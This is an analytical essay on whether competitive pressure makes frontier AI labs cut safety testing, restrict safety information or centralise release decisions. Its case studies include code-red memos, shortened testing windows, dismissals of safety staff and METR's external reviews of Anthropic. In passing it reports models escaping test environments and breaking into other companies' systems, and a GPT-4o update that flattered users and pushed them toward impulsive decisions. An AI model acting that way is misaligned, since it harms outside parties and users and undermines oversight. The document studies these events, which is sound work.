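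Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai dispute the size of the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After correcting what they consider errors in the data and methods of research on unplanned reactor shutdowns, they find a much smaller benefit, which is no longer statistically significant if they leave out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Consolidation could also explain any improvement. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, note that ownership became more concentrated at the same time. Companies that had run one or two reactors gave way to larger operators, who may have run them better.

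So competition may not have made the reactors safer, but the critics did not find that it made them more dangerous. That is enough to refute the claim that market pressure always erodes safety. None of this research measures the risk of a meltdown, which matters most to people near a reactor.

### What the numbers leave out about rigidity

Injury counts don't record who made a decision or what they knew, so the airline, debt and earnings studies can't show whether managers reacted rigidly or made a calculated choice. Madsen doubts that people consciously trade safety for targets, and Caskey and Ozel write of managers losing sight of safety. Both interpretations are reasonable, but neither study measured anyone's attention.

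Where the research shows how people made the decision, it mostly looks calculated. A mechanic who erases fault codes knows the car has a fault. The biologists who planned fewer checks were accepting lower quality in exchange for speed, though fewer checks would also leave them less aware of their own errors.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), as summarized in UCLA Anderson Review, found that workplaces that are easy to reach from corporate headquarters normally commit fewer violations. When managers are under pressure to meet earnings forecasts, these workplaces commit more. This fits the idea that closer control from above can harm safety when senior managers are worried about a target. However, ease of travel is a crude measure of who makes decisions, and the finding doesn't show that control became tighter.

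The same two researchers reported in 2021 that workers make more safety complaints where unemployment benefits are higher, probably because they have less to fear from being fired. If so, some workers in places with lower benefits know about hazards but keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, which could happen even when the firm faces no outside threat.

### The closest match to frontier AI

None of these researchers studied AI labs, so the comparison below is a judgment about how similar the conditions are.

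| Setting | How soon a lapse shows | Who bears the harm | Regulation | Reward for being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | At once if there is a crash, but crashes are rare | Passengers, crew and the airline | Strict | Small |
| Ordinary workplaces | Often within a year | Mostly workers | Moderate | Small |
| Emissions tests | Rarely traceable to one garage | The public | Audits, with some cheating | None |
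| Structural biology | When the team submits its structure | Other scientists | Very light | Large, though smaller than scientists think |
| Nuclear plants | Malfunctions at once, catastrophes almost never | The owner, and the public in a catastrophe | Strict, with power to shut a plant | None |
| Frontier AI | Common faults quickly, rare dangers perhaps only after release | Users and people who never chose the product | Lighter than for nuclear plants | Large, but uncertain |

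Structural biology is probably the best guide to how AI labs will behave. Both fields reward the first to finish, rivals can't easily see each other's progress, and each team largely decides for itself when its work is good enough. If the comparison holds, labs would shorten testing and run fewer checks on their most valuable models, even when the people involved know better. The comparison is a poor guide to the consequences, because another team can redo a bad protein structure, but the harm from a dangerous model may be impossible to undo.

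AI labs are more like emissions testers than airlines in who bears the harm, because some of it can fall on people other than the customer. A customer whose AI system writes good code has little reason to pay for protection against someone else using it to design a weapon. When a fault hurts the customer directly, as when a model deletes files, labs have a commercial reason to fix it, much as airlines do. Market pressure could therefore make a model more reliable without reducing the risk to outsiders.

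Nuclear power and AI could both cause a rare disaster that harms far more people than the owner could compensate. But the incentive Hausman describes requires someone who can stop the plant after a minor malfunction, before anyone gets hurt. For a lab, the equivalent would be a failed safety test that took a profitable model off the market. Even then the incentive might be weaker, because a reactor can earn money for decades while a lab often replaces its best model within a year. A lab whose next model is almost ready has less to lose by skipping repairs to the current one, somewhat like the owner of a plant near closure.

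## What threatens frontier labs, and who decides when the pressure rises?

Threat rigidity can explain a lab's behaviour only if the people running the lab feel threatened. Frontier labs are rich and growing quickly, so they are an odd fit for a theory that scholars often apply to firms in decline. But they also have a lot to lose, and in 2026 they were under pressure from investors, rivals and the US government.

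### What the labs stand to lose

Anthropic's finances are fairly easy to examine because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Only $567 million of that loss came from running the business (the operating loss), according to 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing. Still, Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, and its quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%.

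Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including about $70 billion within twelve months. A full year of revenue at the third quarter's pace would be $68 billion, so without further growth the payments due within twelve months would use up all of it. Anthropic may not have to pay about $213.8 billion of the total, because those commitments depend on conditions, such as partners finding finance, or come with a right to cancel.

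Anthropic isn't close to running out of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its funds at $131 billion before the share sale. The company then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these sums would cover three years of payments at the coming year's rate, though that rate will rise steeply if Anthropic keeps to its plans.

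In March and Shapira's terms, Anthropic's managers are therefore more likely to worry about a target than about survival. The share price sets a demanding target because it values the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Mills argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that labs with such valuations have to keep releasing better models to justify them.

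Rivals make this harder. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users' dislike of some of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI can take over much of the work of improving AI. Customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often more cheaply. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that cheap Chinese open-weight models are eroding the big US labs' commercial advantage.

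Labs compete for investors as well as customers. When Anthropic began the process of going public in June, analysts quoted in Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought being first could be decisive, because investors might not be willing to fund two such large offerings at once. By late October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI's offering in 2027. 吕 reports market talk that OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. Google is in a stronger position because it has other large businesses. Its plan to raise $80 billion for AI could make Anthropic's lead short-lived, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

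In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes frontier labs as being in an existential race for market share. He also expects founders in such a young industry to be overconfident. If he is right about both, labs face an outside threat and expect to beat it, which are the two conditions under which the 1981 article predicts that a group will become more cohesive.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

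The most direct threat to a lab in 2026 came from a customer, the US Defense Department. Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports. Within hours, OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for use on classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety worries, but critics think the agreement still allows a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens.

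Anthropic kept to its position despite the threat. That could have been rigidity, or the company could have weighed the consequences and accepted them. Its refusal also had a commercial benefit, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. OpenAI's deal fits the race models better than it fits threat rigidity, because it shows how little one lab's refusal achieves if a rival is ready to step in.

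At about the same time, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Competition with other labs is a more plausible cause of this change than anger at the Pentagon, because the dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer may do with a model, while the policy is about when Anthropic may develop or release one.

### Two code reds

The hypothesis depends on the threat leaders perceive, so their orders to staff are better evidence than the actual size of the threat. Twice, the leaders of a large AI developer declared a "code red" over a rival's product.

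In December 2022, within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop AI products. 9to5Google, quoting the New York Times, reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai "upended" the work of numerous groups. According to The Decoder, which cites Bloomberg, all Google services with more than a billion users had to adopt generative AI within months.

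Google also planned to change its safety checks, according to a New York Times article, reprinted by Khaleej Times, that drew on a company presentation. Its "Green Lane" initiative pushed the employees who check whether its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products faster. Google also intended to let AI teams do their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. The word "recalibrate" suggests calculation rather than rigidity, because rigid leaders would have stopped noticing the risk instead of planning to accept more of it.

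OpenAI declared a code red on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users, although ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users. In a memo to staff, chief executive Sam Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and for delays to other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* adds that he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer more kinds of question. Daily calls and temporary transfers between teams were meant to help.

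These reported orders are about product quality and priorities, and none of them cuts safety testing. Delaying autonomous agents may even have postponed some risks. The Google episode is therefore much better evidence that a rival's success can affect safety work.

The dispute over when to release GPT-5.2 is closer to a safety decision. *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* repeats a report from The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release forward from later in December because of competition. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, which doesn't say that safety was the reason. OpenAI released the model on 11 December. An executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped but wasn't why the model came out that week, and that OpenAI had worked on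 it for many months.

Both accounts could be largely true. A company can't build a frontier model in ten days, so the memo can't have led OpenAI to build GPT-5.2, but it could have affected the release date. If OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December, the pressure brought the release forward by less than three weeks. Testing for constriction of control would require knowing who chose the date and who turned down the request for a delay, and the published accounts don't establish either.

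OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company's leaders had declared a code red before when they wanted a "focusing effort" on a single topic. These declarations may have become routine, so a new one isn't necessarily a sign of unusual alarm.

### Threat, opportunity or both

Pichai sounded more optimistic in public than the code red would suggest, describing AI in January 2023 as a "substantial opportunity" (Fortune, 2023). Investors were listening, so the remark is weak evidence of what he believed. The reorganization inside Google is more informative. The New York Times called ChatGPT perhaps the first notable threat in decades to Google's $149 billion search business.

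Altman's messages to staff combined alarm with confidence. He warned of "rough vibes" and called it a critical time for ChatGPT, but he promised a model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. He later said Gemini 3 had done less damage than he feared, and he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

Leaders at both labs seem to have expected a loss but believed they could prevent it. König and his co-authors found that established firms whose leaders think this way free up money for a response. Both labs moved people and computing power quickly, so the code reds provide no evidence of resource rigidity. The code reds could still have produced routine rigidity, as happened at the newspapers Gilbert studied.

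### Who can approve or stop a release

The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 provide a baseline for judging whether control tightened. All three labs already gave the final decision to a few senior people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" approved releases that the framework covered, and reported their decision to the board and to an independent trust. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind required approval from a corporate governance body whose members the framework did not name.

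Anthropic has since revised its framework, and OpenAI said in 2026 that it was rewriting its own, so some of these details may have changed.

Because so few people are already in charge, pressure can't move the formal decision much higher. Constriction would more likely mean that advisers lose influence. For example, leaders might consult the advisory group only after announcing a release date.

Ownership affects these decisions too, because the board can replace the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how voting power is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule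 the trust.

Anthropic created the founders' share just before its offering, so control became more concentrated on paper at a time of pressure. But technology founders often keep voting control when they sell shares, whether or not they feel threatened. The arrangement could also protect safety work, if the founders choose to use it that way. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that had barely met analysts' forecasts, and founders whom investors can't outvote have less reason to cut testing to meet a quarterly target.

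### Changes in teams and leaders

The labs have reorganized several times since ChatGPT appeared. The explanations in the table are judgments based on the dates and the known circumstances.

| Change | Date | Pressure at the time | Where control went | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's founders return to review AI strategy | December 2022 | ChatGPT, weeks earlier | Up | Threat |
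| Google plans to let AI teams review their own work | By early 2023 | ChatGPT | Down | A calculated gain in speed |
| Google merges Brain and DeepMind | April 2023 | ChatGPT, five months earlier | Up, to a single head | Threat, along with duplicated work |
| OpenAI's board removes Altman, who then returns | November 2023 | No obvious external trigger | From the board to Altman | Internal conflict |
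| OpenAI closes its Superalignment team | May 2024 | Steady competition | To other teams | Internal conflict and product strategy |
| Safety leaders leave OpenAI | 2026 | Security incidents and a planned share offering | Unclear | Unclear |

Google's response is the best match for constriction of control, but only a partial one. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had spent little time at the company since 2019. In December 2022 they held several meetings with executives, reviewed Google's AI strategy and approved plans to add chatbot features to search, according to a New York Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted. Yet Google also planned to delegate some safety reviews to the teams building the products. The 1981 hypothesis does not clearly account for this combination of centralized strategy and delegated safety review.

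This combination could be more dangerous than either change alone. Senior leaders who want a product quickly would set the goal, and the people they expect to deliver it would judge whether it was safe.

Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* quotes the announcement, which presented the merger as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Brian Kihoon Lee, a former Brain researcher, described Google as moving from "peacetime" to "wartime". He had lost his job in January, so his account is better evidence of the mood at Google than of how the merger was decided. Competition probably explains the timing, but Google had a reason to merge the groups anyway, since both needed the same scarce computing power.

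OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 came from inside the company. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. OpenAI was ahead of its rivals at the time, so competition is a poor explanation for the dismissal.

What happened next looks more like the group behaviour in the 1981 article. The company was suddenly in danger of falling apart, and employees blamed the board and rallied behind their leader. But they also had valuable shares to protect and an offer of jobs at Microsoft, so self-interest would have led many of them to sign the same letter. Either way, the outcome mattered for later safety decisions because it showed that a board with the legal power to remove the chief executive might be unable to use it.

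OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on how to control AI systems much more capable than today's, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Sutskever had been one of the directors who removed Altman. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders. Because the dispute had lasted for months, it doesn't fit the pattern of a sudden response to a rival's release, though competition may well be why OpenAI's leaders cared so much about products.

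OpenAI later closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its mission alignment team in early 2026. Closing a team moves decisions upward only if the team had a say in them, and Superalignment did research but did not approve releases. OpenAI may have lost people who would have noticed problems, but that would reduce what its leaders know more than it would increase their control.

Besides the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026, OpenAI lost several safety leaders that year. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed for less than a year. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares that year, and in July it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken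 into another company's systems.

The departures could fit the hypothesis, which predicts dissent and unstable leadership in a group that blames itself. But Axios gives no exact dates or reasons for them, so tying them to a particular pressure would be guesswork. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work. If he is right, safety staff can influence a lab's leaders by threatening to resign, even without a formal vote on a release.

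Critics also seem able to get a hearing. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, and Mills reports that he has since been invited to speak to current employees about them. He describes continual argument within the companies about whether to stop. These accounts suggest that pressure has not made everyone at the labs conform, although being heard gives safety staff no power over a release.

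## Do labs take in less safety information when rivals gain?

Leaders of a frontier lab can learn of a danger from tests of the new model, from their own staff or from outside reviewers. Threat rigidity predicts that less information will reach them through each of these once a rival pulls ahead. It also predicts that they will neglect information even when using it would take almost no time. A lab calculating its chances in a race would still want that information.

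A late or censored public report is poor evidence of what a lab's leaders know, as Boeing's secrecy about MCAS illustrates.

### Testing windows

Evaluators had a testing window of about a week with a near-final version of GPT-4o before OpenAI launched it in May 2024. The model was OpenAI's first major chance to apply its new safety framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

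OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team did not want to repeat it. He had anticipated the problem, and in April he and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human testers ready in several cities.

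Leaders who had stopped taking in safety information probably wouldn't have paid for all this or planned for a bad result. But the plan protected the launch date as well as the public, since OpenAI would release something in May whatever the tests found. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them. The article doesn't attribute the date to a rival's release. More testing would have delayed the launch, so a lab weighing speed against safety could have made the same choice.

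OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, about three months after launching the model. Outsiders had to wait until then for the results, but the company's leaders had been able to see them in May.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless", and some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

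Here the coverage does blame competition. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of, and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* also describes a company protecting a lead. If that is right, the cut could have been a calculated decision or a rigid response to threat, but not a gamble to catch up. The reports don't connect the cut to a particular gain by a rival, so they can't show whether it followed one.

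OpenAI said it still prioritized safety and pointed to automated tools. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", as Outsource Accelerator reports. Automation is a reasonable defence because a program may do in an afternoon what once took people a week, which makes the number of days spent testing a crude measure of how much a lab learns.

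Former staff also complained that OpenAI had tested earlier "checkpoints", versions saved during a model's development, rather than the final versions it released. This complaint is harder to answer in the same way, because if the tests were automated, repeating them on the final version should have taken little extra work. Not repeating them would be better evidence than a short testing period that OpenAI was taking in less safety information. OpenAI replied that it tested "near final" models, but it is unclear how much these differed from the released ones.

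Published figures on how long evaluators get to test 2026 models are hard to find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary of its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Outside testing before release therefore still happens, but the summary isn't enough to tell whether evaluators get more or less time than before.

The closest thing to evidence of a trend is a 2026 memo by OpenAI's Mark Chen. According to WIRED, he wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn", and that coordinating safety work was a bigger challenge than ever. Shorter cycles leave less time for slow tests, but they may also mean that each model differs less from the one before, so older test results remain useful for longer.

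A lab could lengthen its testing window before release and still know little about the risks it runs by using the model internally for months beforehand. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models in use inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), he also suggests that the tests labs publish may not represent how their staff use the models.

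Labs may also test less out of caution. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests and said it had stopped such tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company gave up some safety information because collecting it had proved dangerous, and it did not cite a rival's gain as a reason. A drop in the number of tests could therefore reflect either caution or a rush to release.

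### The testers who thought something was off

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. A week later OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update had got through its checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward during training, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

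Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model to catch problems the other tests miss. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for it. The company therefore had only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

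The testers' doubts were about as easy to get as safety information can be. OpenAI already knew about them, and a few more hours with the testers might have revealed why they had them. Launching anyway looks like restriction of information. The episode also resembles the call before Challenger's launch, when Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern about the O-rings.

But OpenAI's account mentions no rival, and this was one of a series of updates to the same model. OpenAI was certainly facing competition at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists several moves in the preceding months that worried safety experts, including the launch of the Deep Research tool before its safety report was out. The timing doesn't establish that pressure affected the decision, though. A company with no competitors might also trust two favourable measurements over a vague feeling. To identify the effect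 of pressure, we would need to know how OpenAI had treated its testers' hunches about earlier updates.

OpenAI's reaction after the launch also counts against the idea that it couldn't take in bad news. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. By then, however, the evidence included feedback from ChatGPT's users, which is much harder to overlook than a tester's hunch.

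### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to investigate after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

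OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

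Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. They say he consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

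The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Korbak could have followed the rules as he understood them, and his managers could sincerely believe that he broke them. Neither side has published enough detail to settle the dispute.

A rival's gain doesn't seem to have triggered this. The more obvious pressures were the Hugging Face incident and a press report on 1 September about OpenAI's new Astra model. The three deny being the source of that report. Competition may still have mattered indirectly, because details of an unreleased model are valuable to other labs. Even a company deciding calmly might punish careless handling of them severely.

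Whether information is being restricted depends less on the reasons for the dismissals than on how the remaining staff reacted. According to the letter, former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI's leaders could lose some warnings from people who already know about a problem and need only mention it. However, the three have an obvious grievance, and it would take evidence from current employees to confirm that staff now report fewer concerns.

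The letter also contains evidence against a long-running retreat from outside scrutiny. Its signatories count that summer's work with external auditors among their proudest achievements, and on 12 September Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to abandon this promise, which would have reversed a recent move toward openness.

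Safety information can also fail to spread even when no one is afraid. In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee told the publication Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed". The employee could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. Dividing up information this way may be a response to competition, since it limits leaks, but large companies often do it for ordinary administrative reasons.

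### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR are the best-documented case of outside review. In October 2025 the company published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), along with an internal review and one by METR. By August 2026 its regular six-month risk report ran to 186 pages.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It found that the claim rested partly on a staff survey with too few participants, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed with it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

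Three more reviews followed in October and November. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the danger that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the same access to check what Anthropic had said about automated research.

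| Subject | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (20 October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review, but it removed nothing | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Speed of progress (5 November) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence | Progress was about twice as fast as before |
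| Automated research (5 November) | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Any non-public information | Risk was low, but the models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The main limit of the October review was that it relied solely on Anthropic's own report, which is why Jurkovic and colleagues called their work "relatively lightweight". They judged that report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

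In November METR saw far more, and the limits on access mainly affected its readers. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but outsiders could not check most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even full access might not have settled the question for them, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

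Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the clearest case here of competition restricting safety information, but the restriction was on what left the company. Anthropic's researchers had the evidence and had discussed it with METR. The company withheld it from rivals, as advanced labs do in Ding's model.

A discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report suggests something similar. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was only just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic had some grounds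 for caution, since it also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but its public statement was still firmer than its own analysis supported.

That could become restriction of information if Anthropic's leaders relied on the simpler version, but whoever approved the private report had access to the more careful wording. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

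Rival labs could also review one another's models, but they have done little of this. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation that focused on models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting competition regulators' attention. If so, the labs missed potentially useful warnings because of legal uncertainty, which is enough to explain the loss without panic or a rival's success.

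### More scrutiny during a difficult quarter

Anthropic has been giving outsiders more access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a permanent team of outside evaluators. In October six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. The October review of misalignment took place under an older agreement that included a veto.

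The company has also published unwelcome findings about itself. In the August report it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap earlier. Checking whether a filter is working should be fairly easy, so this was a failure to take in information, but an oversight explains it as well as pressure does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long appendix on the company's monitoring of how its models are used internally, and the company was expanding that monitoring that summer.

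Preparing to share records with an outside group, METR, led Anthropic to find a break-in by one of its models that an earlier search had missed. In July, Anthropic's staff searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models did during tests, for cases in which a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting material for METR, they found a set of transcripts that the search had left out, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

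METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Much of that time fell in the quarter when Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, partly because of the strength of OpenAI's Astra. This fits poorly with the threat-rigidity hypothesis, because if a rival's gains make a lab shut out unwelcome information, we would expect Anthropic to have turned evaluators away during that period.

One explanation is that the July break-ins worried Anthropic more than competition from its rivals did. The 1981 hypothesis predicts that a group will become more open if it blames itself for a threat, and the break-ins happened during Anthropic's own tests. But an outside partner had built those tests, so Anthropic's staff could have blamed the partner. A second explanation is strategic. Amodei wants the leading labs to slow down together, and he called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability"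 of any promise to do so. A lab that wants to persuade its rivals to slow down has a good reason to let someone check that it is slowing down too.

Access also doesn't prove that Anthropic's leaders listen. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely tied to the company to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its autumn assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

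SE Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Most evidence on testing and internal warnings comes from OpenAI, while most evidence on outside review comes from Anthropic, so this evidence can't show how one lab treats all three sources as pressure rises. A stronger test would follow a single lab through a rival's major release and record whether its evaluators kept their access, whether staff raised as many concerns as before, and how long its leaders took to respond to each.

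## Do labs fall back on familiar routines, and what happens to their safety rules?

A frontier lab's most practised routine is its release cycle, in which it trains a larger or better model, runs its established tests, releases the model and patches the faults users find. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update went through the whole cycle, including the quick repair. The cycle works for faults that show up soon and that a lab can undo, but works badly for a model that could do harm inside the company before release.

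Threat rigidity predicts that labs under pressure will keep to this cycle even when their models change in kind, for example from answering questions to working alone for days or helping to build their successors.

### Old tests and new models

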